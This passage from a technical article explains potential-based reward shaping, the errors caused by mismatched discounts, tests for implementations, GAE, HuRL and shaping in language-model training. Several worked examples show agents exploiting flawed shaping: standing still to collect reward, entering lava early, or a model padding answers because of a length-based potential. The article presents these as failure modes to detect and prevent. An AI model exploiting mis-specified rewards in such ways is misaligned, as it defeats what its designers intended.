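The two results also measure loss differently. Scaling both rewards to length 1 discards their size, so the distance can jump when the leftover reward grows only slightly. In the two-loop task the agent makes a single choice, so scaling preserves only which loop is better under a reward. With β = 1, the distance between the shaped and unshaped rewards is 0 when K = 0.89 and 1 when K = 0.91. In the second case the agent loses only 0.9 of a possible 9, but that is the entire difference between the two loops.

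The span bound is the more useful result for a designer who wrote the potential. An observer who has only inferred the reward can't use the bound, because they don't know the potential's span. The observer probably doesn't know the agent's exact discount either, since, as Skalse and Abate note, published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. The observer could instead restrict which rewards to consider. For example, if each candidate rewards only a single transition, no two candidates differ by potential shaping, and Skalse and Abate point out that the theorem no longer applies. This restriction helps only if the true reward also rewards only a single transition.

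### Testing an implementation

A designer can check for a mismatch before a training run goes wrong. The tests below need the discount γ that the learner uses, so the designer should read it from the learner's settings. A test that takes γ from the shaping code will repeat any error there.

The quickest test for a discount mismatch is to have the agent stand still. A step from s back to s should have a shaping reward of (γ − 1)Φ(s), which is −0.1 when γ = 0.99 and Φ(s) = 10. If the code returns 0, the discount is missing, and if it returns −0.5, the shaping discount is 0.95. Φ(s) must be nonzero, because otherwise every discount gives a shaping reward of 0. If the agent can't stand still in the task, the designer can call the shaping function directly with s as both arguments.

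A longer test adds up the discounted shaping rewards around a cycle. If the cycle starts and ends at state s and takes n steps, the sum must be (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s). Suppose the courier starts at the depot, which has a potential of 1, and γ = 0.9. The near trip gives 0.8 − 0.9 × 1.1 = −0.19, which equals 0.9² − 1, and the far trip gives −0.344, which equals 0.9⁴ − 1. With β = 1, the sums would be 0.1 and 0.523.

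A designer should discount the rewards before adding them up. Without this discounting, the shaping rewards on the near trip sum to −0.3 when the code is correct and to 0 when the code omits the discount from the shaping term, so a designer who expects a round trip to sum to 0 would approve the faulty version.

The cycle test also catches errors that standing still does not reveal. Many training programs clip rewards to a fixed range. If the program clips each shaping reward to between −1 and 1, the courier's last step on the far trip gives −1 instead of −3.1, and the discounted sum becomes 1.19. Standing still at the depot would still give the correct −0.1. The designer should therefore add up the shaping rewards after any clipping or rescaling. Where the agent can't return to an earlier state, the designer can instead compare two paths with the same start, end and number of steps. Jenner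 and colleagues proved that matched shaping gives both paths the same discounted sum.

The most thorough test is to build a copy of the task small enough to list every state in a table, and to solve it exactly with and without shaping. If the copy has final states, their potential must be zero. Each state's optimal value with shaping should equal its optimal value without shaping minus its potential. For the courier's depot at γ = 0.9, that is 10.60 − 1 = 9.60, but with β = 1 the solver returns 12.12. Comparing only the optimal policies would miss this error, because the courier takes the far trip with both β = 0.9 and β = 1. A mismatch too small to change the optimal policies in the copy may still change them in the full task.

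Another useful check is to solve the copy with the task reward set to zero. Correct shaping then gives each state s a value of −Φ(s) and makes all actions in that state equally good, up to rounding error. Any larger difference between actions must come from the shaping code.

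## Training with a lower discount on purpose

Designers often train an agent with a lower discount than the task's. An agent with return discount γ gives little weight to rewards more than about 1/(1 − γ) steps away, a distance called its effective horizon. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 shortens the horizon from 100 steps to 10, so random events far in the future add less noise to the agent's estimates. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared ten discounts between 0.5 and 1 on small tasks. The best was 0.938 (a horizon of about 16 steps) when rewards were clustered and 0.969 (about 32 steps) when they were more dispersed.

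With a lower discount, the agent neglects whatever lies beyond its horizon. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) points out that lowering the discount is not feasible when a task is long and rewards are sparse. A potential can help here by giving the agent an immediate signal of how good the next state is. Bahrpeyma describes a 2003 account by Laud and DeJong in which shaping reduces the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward.

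In this section, β is both the shaping discount and the task discount, and the agent trains with a smaller γ. The leftover reward (β − γ)Φ(s') is meant to compensate for the lower weight that γ gives future rewards.

### The optimal value function as the potential

If the potential Φ is V*, the optimal value function under the task discount β, the agent can train with any discount γ from 0 up to but not including 1 and still learn the right policy. The expected shaped reward, E[r + βV*(s')] − V*(s), equals Q*(s, a) − V*(s), where Q* is the optimal action-value function under β. This difference doesn't depend on γ, and it is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. For any γ in that range, a policy that always takes optimal actions therefore has an expected total of zero, the highest possible, and a policy that takes a worse action in some state has a negative total from that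 state. The shaped task thus has exactly the same optimal policies as the original task.

At a task discount of 0.9, the courier's V* is 10.60 at the depot, 11.54 at the near shop, and 11.78, 13.09 and 14.54 along the far trip. The shaped reward is 0.9 × 11.54 − 10.60 = −0.21 for setting out for the near shop and 0 for every other move. The agent therefore takes the far trip at every training discount, whereas without shaping it would switch to the near trip at training discounts below 0.82.

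The same potential gives no such protection if the shaping discount is wrong for the task. Suppose the task discount is 0.9 and an agent can either take a reward of 10 now or enter a waiting state that gives 11 on the next step. The task ends after either reward. The two options are worth 10 and 9.9, so V* is 10 at the start and 11 in the waiting state. The final state has potential 0.

| Shaping discount β | Take 10 now | Enter the waiting state | Collect 11 there | Agent chooses |
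|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (the task discount) | 10 − 10 = 0 | 0.9 × 11 − 10 = −0.1 | 11 − 11 = 0 | 10 now |
| 1 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 11 − 10 = 1 | 11 − 11 = 0 | to wait |

Setting β = 1 adds 1.1 to the value of waiting and reverses the choice. The training discount makes no difference in either row, because the only nonzero reward comes on the first step. So a designer who has V* can lower the discount in the learner's settings, but must keep the task discount in the shaping term.

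The scale of the potential also matters when the training discount is lower. When the two discounts match, using 2V* as the potential instead of V* does not change the best policy. In this example, with β = 0.9, doubling gives potentials of 20 and 22. After shaping, taking 10 now is worth −10 and waiting is worth −0.2 − 11γ, so the agent wrongly waits whenever γ is below about 0.89. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) proposes any increasing function of the value function as an ideal potential for theorem proving. This is safe when the discounts match, as the paper assumes, but would not be safe with a lower training discount.

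Designers do not have V*, since finding it would mean solving the task. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, studied what happens when the potential differs from V* by an error ε. They had the agent add up shaped rewards over only the next k steps, rather than lowering the discount. They constructed a task in which looking one step ahead loses at least βε/(1 − β), and proved that looking k steps ahead loses at most β^k ε/(1 − β^k), both up to a constant factor. At β = 0.99, these expressions are 99ε for one step and about 9.5ε for ten. Sun and colleagues credit Andrew Ng's 2003 dissertation with the corresponding result for discounts, that a potential close to V* lets the designer lower the discount with little loss in performance.

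### Generalized advantage estimation

The most widely used method with this structure takes its potential from the agent's own estimates. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) presented it in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* for policy-gradient methods, which gradually make better-than-average actions more likely. These methods need to estimate each action's advantage, Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), which is how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour. They typically also learn an approximate value function V, called the critic.

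Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) first shapes each reward with the critic as the potential:

δ_t = r_t + βV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

It then adds up the shaped rewards with a steeper discount, λβ, where λ is between 0 and 1:

Â_t = δ_t + λβ δ_{t+1} + (λβ)² δ_{t+2} + …

The product λβ corresponds to the training discount γ. If λ = 1, the two discounts match, the potentials cancel, and the estimate is the observed return minus V(s_t). This estimate is right on average but noisy, because it includes randomness from every later step. If λ = 0, only δ_t is left, which has little noise but depends heavily on the critic.

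Suppose the critic is exact for the current policy, so V = V^π under discount β. The agent follows π after the first action, so the expected value of each later δ is zero. Every λ then gives the correct advantage on average, and a smaller λ only removes noise. The argument is the same as for V*, with the current policy in place of the optimal one. When the critic is wrong, the later terms don't average to zero, and discounting them with λ < 1 introduces an error.

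Schulman and colleagues judged their agents by undiscounted reward, so they had three discounts: 1 for the task, β for the critic and λβ for the sum. A β below 1 distorts the result even if the critic is accurate, whereas a λ below 1 does so only if the critic is inaccurate. They suggest this is why the best λ in their tests was much lower than the best β.

On the classic task of balancing a pole on a cart, with 21 random seeds, the best results came from β between 0.96 and 0.99 and λ between 0.92 and 0.99. For a simulated two-legged robot learning to walk, with nine seeds, they came from β between 0.99 and 0.995 and λ between 0.96 and 0.99. With β = 0.99 and λ = 0.96, the critic has a horizon of 100 steps, but the sum has a horizon of only 20, or a fifth of a second of simulated movement, so nearly all the information about a step's consequences has to come from the critic. The extra discount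 did not help when the robot had to stand up from the floor, where λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 did about equally well.

A designer can also add a potential Φ to an agent that already uses GAE. The shaping term should use the critic's discount β, even though the agent sums shaped rewards with λβ. Adding βΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward changes δ exactly as adding Φ to the critic would, so at first the potential corrects an untrained critic. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that once the critic has learned V − Φ, each δ is the same as it would have been without shaping, and so is the whole estimate for any λ. This holds exactly only if the program gives final states zero potential, handles time limits correctly, and does not rescale rewards.

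### Heuristic-guided reinforcement learning

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a general method for using prior knowledge, which they call HuRL. The designer supplies a heuristic h, a guess at V* based on knowledge of the task or on earlier data. The agent then trains on the reward

r + (1 − λ)βh(s')

with discount λβ. At λ = 1 this is the original task. At λ = 0 the agent simply picks the action with the highest immediate reward plus discounted heuristic.

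This is mismatched shaping without the part that has no effect on the best policy. Take h as the potential, keep β in the shaping term and train with γ = λβ. As before, the shaped reward splits into

r + βh(s') − h(s) = [r + (β − γ)h(s')] + [γh(s') − h(s)].

The last bracket is matched shaping for the training discount, so dropping it doesn't change the optimal policies. Since β − γ = (1 − λ)β, the remaining terms are the reward HuRL uses. In the earlier example, the courier trained at 0.8 with a shaping discount of 0.9. Dropping the bracket there raises the values of both trips by 1, from 4.22 and 4.60 to 5.22 and 5.60, so the difference between them stays the same.

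Cheng and colleagues dropped it to keep values within the task's original range, because learning algorithms can be sensitive to the scale of rewards. If task rewards lie between 0 and 1, every value in the task lies between 0 and 1/(1 − β). When the heuristic also lies in that range, so do all the values in the HuRL version. The full shaped reward does not guarantee this.

#### Regret and bias

HuRL can fall short because the agent has not fully solved the modified task, or because the modified task has a different solution from the original. Cheng and colleagues separate these two losses. Write Ṽ for values in the modified task, Ṽ* for the best of them, and E_π for an average over the states a policy π visits in the original task, with a visit at step t weighted by β^t. For any policy,

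V*(s_0) − V^π(s_0) = regret + bias,

where

regret = λ[Ṽ*(s_0) − Ṽ^π(s_0)] + [(1 − λ)/(1 − β)] · E_π[Ṽ*(s) − Ṽ^π(s)],

bias = [V*(s_0) − Ṽ*(s_0)] + [β(1 − λ)/(1 − β)] · E_π[h(s') − Ṽ*(s')].

"Bias" here means the error from solving a modified task. The bias of a policy under average reward is a different quantity, which measures how much more total reward the policy is expected to collect from a given starting state than it would by earning its long-run average at every step.

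The regret is zero if the agent solves the modified task perfectly from every state. Doing well from the starting state s_0 is not enough. At λ = 0, for example, a policy can have the best possible value from s_0 without having learned anything about what to do afterwards. The agent has to act well in every state it visits, and Cheng and colleagues note that algorithms such as Q-learning, which can learn from any experience, meet this requirement.

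Lowering λ shortens the horizon, which makes the regret easier to reduce with limited experience, but it can increase the bias. If h = V*, then Ṽ* = V* and the bias is zero for every λ, as the earlier proof implies. If h is within ε of V* everywhere, Cheng and colleagues prove that the bias is at most

[(1 − γ)/(1 − β)]² · ε.

An earlier line of their proof simplifies to a smaller bound, 2(β − γ)ε/(1 − β). With β = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the first bound is about 35ε and the second 9.9ε. The second also falls to zero as γ approaches β, as it should, because the modified task then becomes the original one. The span bound from the previous section cannot replace either, because it bounds the loss under the training discount.

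Adding a constant to h changes neither the regret nor the bias. Cheng and colleagues claim more than their result shows when they conclude that only the relative ordering of states matters. Doubling V* keeps that ordering, but it still led the agent to the wrong choice in the waiting example.

#### Improvable heuristics

A heuristic does the most damage where it is too high. Suppose h is 0 everywhere except in a dead end with no rewards, where it is 100. A short-sighted agent will walk into the dead end. Cheng and colleagues rule this out by requiring that the heuristic be improvable, which means that in every state s

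max_a E[r + βh(s')] ≥ h(s).

In other words, some action must make the immediate reward plus the discounted heuristic at least as high as the heuristic's value at the current state. The dead end does not meet this condition, because staying there gives only 99 at β = 0.99.

Applying the inequality repeatedly shows that a bounded improvable heuristic never exceeds V*. It never exceeds Ṽ* either, so the second term of the bias cannot be positive. The remaining bias depends only on how far h underestimates V* along the path of the optimal policy. A heuristic of zero is improvable if no task reward is negative. The value function of any policy is also improvable, so designers can build an improvable heuristic from recorded behaviour, even poor behaviour.

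An improvable heuristic is not necessarily useful, as a small example from the same paper shows. An agent moves left or right along a chain of ten states, and at a discount of 0.9 it should always go right. When Cheng and colleagues halved the discount (λ = 0.5) and used a heuristic of zero, the agent learned a short-sighted policy instead. Using that policy's value function as the heuristic did not fix this. The agent did learn to always go right when the heuristic was the value function of a random policy, because those values followed the same trend as V*, even though the random policy earned less from the starting state than the short-sighted one. Both heuristics were improvable because both were value functions of policies.

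#### Experiments

Cheng and colleagues tested HuRL on five simulated robot tasks with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control. For four of the tasks, they built the heuristic by training a network to predict returns from about 500,000 steps recorded by 50 policies of varying quality. The agents in these four tasks also started from a policy that imitated the recorded data. In the fifth task, the agent received a reward of −1 at every step until a robot arm reached a target, and the heuristic was mainly −100 times the distance to the target. They tuned the ordinary SAC agent first, then tuned λ for HuRL, and ran each method with 30 new random seeds.

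HuRL learned faster in all five tasks, though the gain was small for the running robot HalfCheetah, and on the swimming robot it may have settled on a worse policy. On the reaching task, SAC performed poorly with or without ordinary matched shaping, while HuRL quickly reached the best performance with a training discount of 0.45, half the task discount of 0.9. On the hopping robot, the best λ was about 0.95. With a task discount of 0.999, this λ shortened the horizon from 1,000 steps to about 20. Performance dropped when λ rose above 0.98.

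Lowering the discount without a heuristic did not improve on SAC with the imitation start. Adding the heuristic as ordinary shaping while keeping the old discount did worse than SAC on the original reward. The improvement therefore came from combining the two. But Cheng and colleagues did not test the full shaping term with the lower discount, so it is unclear how much dropping the neutral part contributed.

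A harder test of HuRL used the algorithm PPO on 16 procedurally generated video games, with the same settings for every game and 20 runs per game. HuRL improved on PPO's results in half of the games and matched them in most of the rest. These gains required extra training, because the heuristics came from policies saved during an earlier PPO run on each game. That run lasted 8 million steps, as long as the runs in the comparison.

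### Raising the discount during training

A poor heuristic doesn't have to limit the final policy if the training discount rises to the task discount by the end of training. HuRL allows λ to increase over training for this reason. In *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis*, the training discount rises linearly from 0, where the agent just follows the potential. The leftover reward shrinks to zero as the training discount approaches the task discount.

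The potential comes from a value function learned from earlier practice, which estimates how quickly the robot can reach nearby states, and a few demonstrations, which show the rest of the way to the goal. The paper proves that an agent with a discount of 0 will reach the goal in a deterministic task if two conditions hold. Every state must have a demonstrated state within range, and some action must always raise the estimated value of reaching that demonstrated state by at least a fixed percentage. The estimates don't otherwise have to be accurate.

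In the experiments, a robot arm had to push a puck into a slot with walls on three sides. The table gives the mean final success rate of ten agents per method, with the median in brackets. "Replay" means the agent also trained on the recorded demonstrations, and "rising discount" means the training discount started at 0.

| Method | One starting area | Two starting areas | One area, 3D point-cloud input |
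|---|---|---|---|
| Replay only | 30% (0%) | 47% (46%) | 85% (94%) |
| Shaping | 88% (98%) | 95% (95%) | 93% (95%) |
| Shaping, rising discount | 69% (98%) | 76% (94%) | 95% (94%) |
| Shaping and replay | 99% (99%) | 77% (95%) | 94% (95%) |
| Shaping and replay, rising discount | 99% (100%) | 76% (96%) | 95% (95%) |

Shaping made a large difference to the final success rates, but the rising discount barely changed the medians. The lower means in the third row come from a few agents that did badly, which could be chance with ten agents per method. The paper reports that a rising discount can speed up learning substantially, but these success rates give no sign that it leads to a better policy.

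*PhysEDA* (2026), a method for laying out electronic circuits, reduces the weight of the shaping term to zero over training and keeps the discount fixed. With matched shaping, the optimal policy is the same at every weight, so the schedule affects only how the agent learns. Unless the potential suits every discount, as V* does, raising the discount during training changes the optimal policy, and the agent may have to unlearn what it learned early on.

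### Developments since 2023

HuRL's closest successor, *Improving Offline RL by Blending Heuristics* (Geng, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2023), addresses agents that must learn from a fixed dataset without trying anything new. The method uses the return that followed each recorded step as the heuristic, and rewrites the dataset's rewards and discounts before training. One version sets the discount separately for each recorded run, so that if the run went well, the agent relies more on the observed return and less on its own estimates. Across 27 datasets and four learning algorithms, the method improved performance by 9% on average, and by more than 50% in some cases where the original algorithm had been unreliable. Geng and colleagues also found that lowering the discount without a heuristic could make the agent too pessimistic and hurt its performance.

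*AdaGamma* (2026) learns the discount by training a network to set one for each state, and shows that this can go wrong if the training objective is badly chosen. When the network was trained only to reduce the squared error of the agent's value predictions, it set nearly the same discount everywhere, and without extra penalties it set the lowest one allowed. A lower discount makes this error easier to reduce because a shorter future is easier to predict. Good potentials have also become easier to obtain. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gets them from models that interpret images and text, though it keeps the two discounts equal.

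GAE remains in use, including for training language models, where each action is a generated token and the reward often comes only at the end. With β = 1, the extra discount λ alone determines how much of that reward reaches the early tokens. At λ = 0.99, the first token of a 1,000-token answer receives the final reward with a weight of about 0.00004, so its estimated advantage comes almost entirely from the critic. Several recent methods therefore adjust λ to the length L of the answer:

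λ = 1 − 1/(αL),

where α is a constant chosen by the designer. For long answers, the weight at the first token is then about e^(−1/α), whatever the length. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) found that a fixed λ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but performance on held-out problems then declined. Setting λ = 1 avoided the decline and learned more slowly. The best compromise was the length-dependent rule with α = 0.4, which keeps about 8% of the final reward at the first token.

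Useful values can be so close to 1 that a search over only 0.95, 0.99 and 1 would miss them. *Le Critique* (2026) compared λ = 1 with λ = 0.999888 on a set of reasoning problems, and the lower value did significantly better, averaged over two seeds. With λ = 0.999888, the first of 8,192 tokens still receives about 40% of the final reward.

Many developers have dropped the critic. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) trace this to the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO. GRPO scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. They compared it with PPO, which uses a critic and GAE, in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when each update used few samples, and GRPO caught up as the number grew. On mathematics problems, GRPO overtook PPO from about 1,000 samples per update when λ was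 low enough that PPO relied almost entirely on its critic. With λ closer to 1, the two methods tied at the largest sample sizes tested. More samples reduce noise, but they cannot correct the error that a steep discount introduces when the critic is wrong.

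## Undiscounted tasks that end, time limits and language-model training

Much language-model training uses no discount. The model writes an answer, and a checker scores it when it ends. Mazes, games and household chores also end, and designers often judge an agent on them by its total reward or success rate. In these cases the return discount γ is 1, and shaping is certain to preserve the best policy only if the shaping discount β is also 1 and the potential of the final state does not depend on what the agent does.

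### What the shaping rewards add up to

With β = γ = 1, the shaping rewards of a run through states s_0, s_1, …, s_T add up to

Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

The starting potential is the same for every policy, but the final potential may differ. Without discounting, the final potential counts in full however long the run lasts. Suppose a maze has one exit worth 5 with a potential of 0, and another worth 3 with a potential of 4. If the starting potential is 0, the shaped returns are 5 and 7, so the agent takes the exit worth 3.

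Grześ's rule, which sets the potential to zero in every final state, prevents this. At γ = 1, any other constant also works if every run ends and all final states share it, but when γ < 1 only zero works. For example, if all final states have a potential of 50 and γ = 0.99, the agent collects 45.2 from that potential in a 10-step run and 40.9 in a 20-step run, so it gains 4.3 by finishing sooner.

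If β is below 1 while γ = 1, the sum contains the leftover reward as well:

Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0) − (1 − β)[Φ(s_1) + Φ(s_2) + … + Φ(s_T)].

The span bound on the agent's loss contains the factor |β − γ|/(1 − γ), so it grows to infinity as γ approaches 1 with β fixed. At γ = 1, only the length of the run limits the loss.

### Standing still at a distance of 100

Suppose an agent starts 100 steps from a goal worth 10. The potential is minus the distance to the goal, γ = 1, and the designer has put β = 0.99 in the shaping term out of habit. Standing still at the start then pays

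0.99 × (−100) − (−100) = 1

per step. Walking straight to the goal brings 100 for closing the distance, 0.01 × (99 + 98 + … + 1) = 49.5 in leftover reward, and 10 for the goal, a total of 159.5. If the program stops each run at a time limit and leaves the potential as it is there, standing still wins once the limit reaches 160 steps. An agent that can see the clock does better still by waiting at the start until 100 steps remain and then walking, because each step of delay earns 1.

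Setting the potential to zero at the time limit makes this failure worse. An agent that stands still then receives a reward of 100 instead of 1 on the last step, so its total over T steps is T + 99. This is more than it would get by walking straight to the goal, under any time limit long enough to reach it.

Adding a constant to the potential, which is harmless in an endless discounted task, can also change the outcome here. Raising every potential except the final one by c changes the total of a T-step run by

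−c − (1 − β)c(T − 1).

The second part depends on the length of the run unless β = 1. The table gives the totals for a time limit of 200 steps and a potential of 0 at the goal. At the time limit, the program either leaves the potential unchanged ("kept") or sets it to 0 ("zeroed").

| Potential before the goal | β | Walk to the goal | Stand still, kept | Stand still, zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
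| −distance | 1 | 110 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 − distance | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 − distance | 1 | −90 | 0 | −100 |
| −distance | 0.99 | 159.5 | 200 | 299 |
| 100 − distance | 0.99 | −39.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 − distance | 0.99 | −238.5 | −200 | −299 |

Walking gets its true lead of 10 in all three cases only when β = 1 and the potential is zeroed. When the program keeps the potential at the time limit, a shift of 200 makes standing still the better choice even with β = 1, because the agent loses its potential when it reaches the goal but keeps it when it stands still. In the last row, walking beats standing still if the potential is zeroed, but only because each step of standing still now subtracts 1 from the return. With a limit of 139 steps or fewer, standing still would be better there too.

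The opposite mismatch, with β = 1 and γ = 0.99, is milder because the discount limits the leftover reward. With minus the distance as the potential, standing still now earns no shaping reward and each step towards the goal earns 1. The discounted shaping rewards of the walk total 63.4, and the goal adds 3.7. The agent still walks to the goal, as it should, but its return for doing so is about 18 times what the task alone would give. If the starting position gave a reward of 0.3 per step, staying there forever would be worth 30 and would be the right choice over a goal worth 3.7. The shaped agent would still leave, because its return for walking to the goal would be 67.1.

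A positive potential can instead discourage the agent from reaching the goal, as it did for the agent that never left its loop. If the potential is 200 − distance before the goal and 0 at the goal, walking to the goal is worth −6.9 after discounting, while standing still is worth 0.

### Time limits

Whether a program should zero the potential at a time limit depends on why the limit exists. If the limit is part of the task, as in a timed game, running out of time ends the task, so the potential there should be zero. The agent also needs to observe the time remaining, because the best action can depend on it.

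Other time limits only split training into manageable pieces, and the task itself would continue past them. The program should then leave Φ(s_T) unchanged and add its estimate of the rewards still to come, which is called bootstrapping. After shaping, the correct estimate for the last state is V(s_T) − Φ(s_T). The −Φ(s_T) cancels the Φ(s_T) left by the telescoping sum, so the last state's potential again drops out of the total.

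Some of the potential remains if a program neither zeroes it nor bootstraps. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculated how much this matters in their navigation experiments, where γ = 0.99 and each run stopped after 324 steps. A run that reaches a final state collects −Φ(s_0) in discounted shaping reward. A run that times out collects γ^324 Φ(s_324) on top of that. The difference between the values of any two policies can therefore change by at most

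2γ^324 max|Φ| ≈ 0.077 max|Φ|.

Their potentials are never positive, which halves the largest possible change. For comparison, the potential at the start of their task is −1, and reaching the goal in 20 steps has a discounted value of about 0.78.

The bound is small because the time limit is more than three times the agent's effective horizon of 100 steps. It would be 0.73 max|Φ| with a limit of 100 steps, 1.45 max|Φ| with γ = 0.999 and the original limit, and 2 max|Φ| with β = γ = 1 and any limit.

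The usual theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state, but their agent did not. The telescoping sum holds for every run, however the agent chose its actions, so the same bound covers agents that see only part of the state.

### The navigation experiments

Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents with PPO on 9-by-9 grids divided by a line of wall or lava with a single gap. The agent started in one corner and the goal was in the opposite one. Reaching the goal gave a reward between 0.1 and 1, with faster runs earning more. Stepping into lava ended the run with no reward. They compared a potential based on straight-line distance with one based on the shortest path around obstacles, and trained ten agents per condition, 160 in all.

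The table shows the results on the lava grid. "Learning score" is the area under the success curve during training, from 0 to 1, and "early deaths" is the share of runs that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps. The first number in each cell is for agents that saw a 7-by-7 patch, and the second is for those that saw a 5-by-5 patch.

| Added reward | Learning score | Final success | Early deaths |
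|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 / 0.44 | 76% / 71% | 23% / 19% |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 / 0.45 | 61% / 71% | 53% / 58% |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 / 0.79 | 93% / 89% | 29% / 43% |
| Bonus for progress only | 0.00 / not tested | 0% / not tested | 8% / not tested |

The shortest-path potential helped because it leads the agent through the gap. Without shaping, 88% of the runs that timed out in the 7-by-7 condition had never crossed the lava line. The shortest-path potential's improvement over no shaping was barely statistically significant with the larger view and clearer with the smaller one. The straight-line potential gave no detectable benefit on the lava grid.

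The bonus in the last row rewarded every increase in the straight-line potential but did not penalize decreases. None of the 20 agents trained with it, ten on each type of grid, learned the task. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells earned a discounted total of about 2, roughly as much as reaching the goal.

Matched shaping caused a less obvious problem. Lava is a final state, so its potential is zero, while non-final states have negative potentials. Halfway to the goal, under the straight-line potential, stepping into lava gave a shaping reward of about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The total discounted shaping reward is the same whether a run ends in lava or at the goal, so lava is never the best choice. An untrained agent has not learned this yet, and with either potential it died more often early in training than it did without shaping.

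The shaping in these experiments was matched, with a discount of 0.99 in both the shaping term and the agent's return. Besides progress, the shaping includes the per-step part −0.01Φ(s'), which is positive here. Without discounting, this part adds up to 3.24 for an agent that stays at the starting distance for all 324 steps, compared with about 0.1 for a successful run of 20 steps. These totals show the same effect as in the standing-still example, on a small scale, and only the discount in the agent's return keeps the shaping neutral.

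A designer who saw the agent earning reward for standing still might delete the per-step part. That would leave only the reward for progress, with β = 1, and create a mismatch that the original shaping did not have. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not test this change, but its expected effect on an agent that has not found the gap can be calculated. With matched shaping, an agent that dies early collects 1 in discounted shaping reward, and one that stays at the starting distance until time runs out collects 0.96. With progress alone, an agent that stays until time runs out collects 0, while one that stays for four steps and enters the lava on the fifth still collects 0.96. Reaching the goal would remain the best outcome, but dying would become much better than continuing to search.

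### Potentials for language models

A language model writing an answer also fits the MDP framework. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the run ends when the model produces an end-of-text marker. A potential can then score unfinished text.

In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict, at each token, how much text is still to come. If L tokens remain, the prediction target is −(1 − γ^L), which rises towards 0 as the end approaches. They propose using the prediction as a potential for shaping. To leave the best policy unchanged, they require that the shaping term and the return use the same discount, and that the potential is fixed and equals zero at the end of the text. They did not train a language model with this shaping.

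Their potential is meant to reward progress towards the end of an answer, but it would reward length if someone used it in a typical undiscounted training run without changing the shaping discount. Where the predictions are accurate, βΦ(s') − Φ(s) averages 1 − β per token. With β = 0.999, the undiscounted shaping reward totals about 1 for a 1,000-token answer and about 8 for an 8,000-token answer. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the model would gain far more from writing at length than from answering correctly.

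The potential does not have to stay fixed during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* improves its potential throughout training, relying on a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that allows this. As Bahrpeyma explains, the shaping term must use the current potential when the agent arrives in a state and the same version when it leaves one step later, so that the terms cancel as they do with a fixed potential. A program that stores old transitions and recomputes only the arrival potential breaks this cancellation. If it recomputes both potentials with the current version, each stored transition again has ordinary matched shaping. Zhang and colleagues still have a practical reason to freeze the potential, because a changing one gives the learner a moving target.

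*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) takes its potential from a language model's judgements. Its invariance proof concerns the limit of an undiscounted return, but the training algorithm relies on a critic's value estimates. The paper argues that the guarantee carries over as long as the critic receives the same shaped reward throughout. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the critic can still discount that reward by a γ that differs from β, in which case the leftover reward remains. The pilot experiment ran without shaping, so it provides no evidence for or against the paper's argument.

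*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that the net change in potential around a loop is exactly zero. However, shaping around a loop is guaranteed to add zero to the return only if β and γ are both 1. A reader who removes the discount from the shaping term to get that zero, and then trains with γ = 0.99, creates a mismatch. The guide also states that shaping speeds up learning by 5 to 50 times when rewards are sparse. The navigation results contradict this as a general rule, since one of the two potentials produced no detectable improvement on either grid.

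Language models also write reward functions as code. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* trained agents on such code with a return discount of 0.99, without claiming policy invariance. A typical component is a one-time bonus of 0.2 for picking up a key. Without discounting, this acts like a potential that rises by 0.2 at the pickup and never returns to zero, so a run that ends with the key gets 0.2 more reward from this component than one that ends without it. This is harmless if every route to the goal needs the key, but otherwise it can encourage a detour.

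The results varied widely between tasks. On one grid with a locked door, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without shaping and 97.6% after the language model had revised its code in response to training results. On a small lava grid, average success was 64% without shaping, 38% with the first version of the code and 54% with the revised one. One of the automatic checks warns the language model when the average shaped reward is above 0.5 but fewer than 20% of runs succeed, which is the symptom of the standing-still problem.

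### Rewards for whole answers

In many training methods, a response receives a single score at the end. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) defines shaping as γφ(s') − φ(s), where φ is the potential, and cites the invariance theorem. But its starting objective has no discount. That objective is a single score for the finished response, minus a penalty for straying from the original model. If the shaping enters as a single step from the prompt to the response, it adds γφ(response) − φ(prompt). The second term is the same for all responses to a prompt. The first is a bonus for the response, so invariance requires φ to be zero for every finished response, and the shaping then can't distinguish one response from another.

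GRPO has the same difficulty because its standard form gives every token of an answer the same credit. If a designer sums the undiscounted shaping rewards over each answer, with a final potential of zero, and adds the total to the score, every answer to a prompt gains the same amount, −Φ(prompt). GRPO removes this amount when it subtracts the group's average, so correct shaping has no effect on training.

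A reward for the quality of a finished answer does have an effect, because it acts as a final potential that the agent controls. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge how well organised and efficient a chain of reasoning is. In their GRPO runs, a wrong answer scored 0 and a right answer scored between 0.8 and 1, depending on the quality of its reasoning. Two right answers tie under the original reward, but the better-reasoned answer scores higher under the new one. Strictly, some optimal policies therefore stop being optimal, although the researchers state that the new reward preserves the full set.

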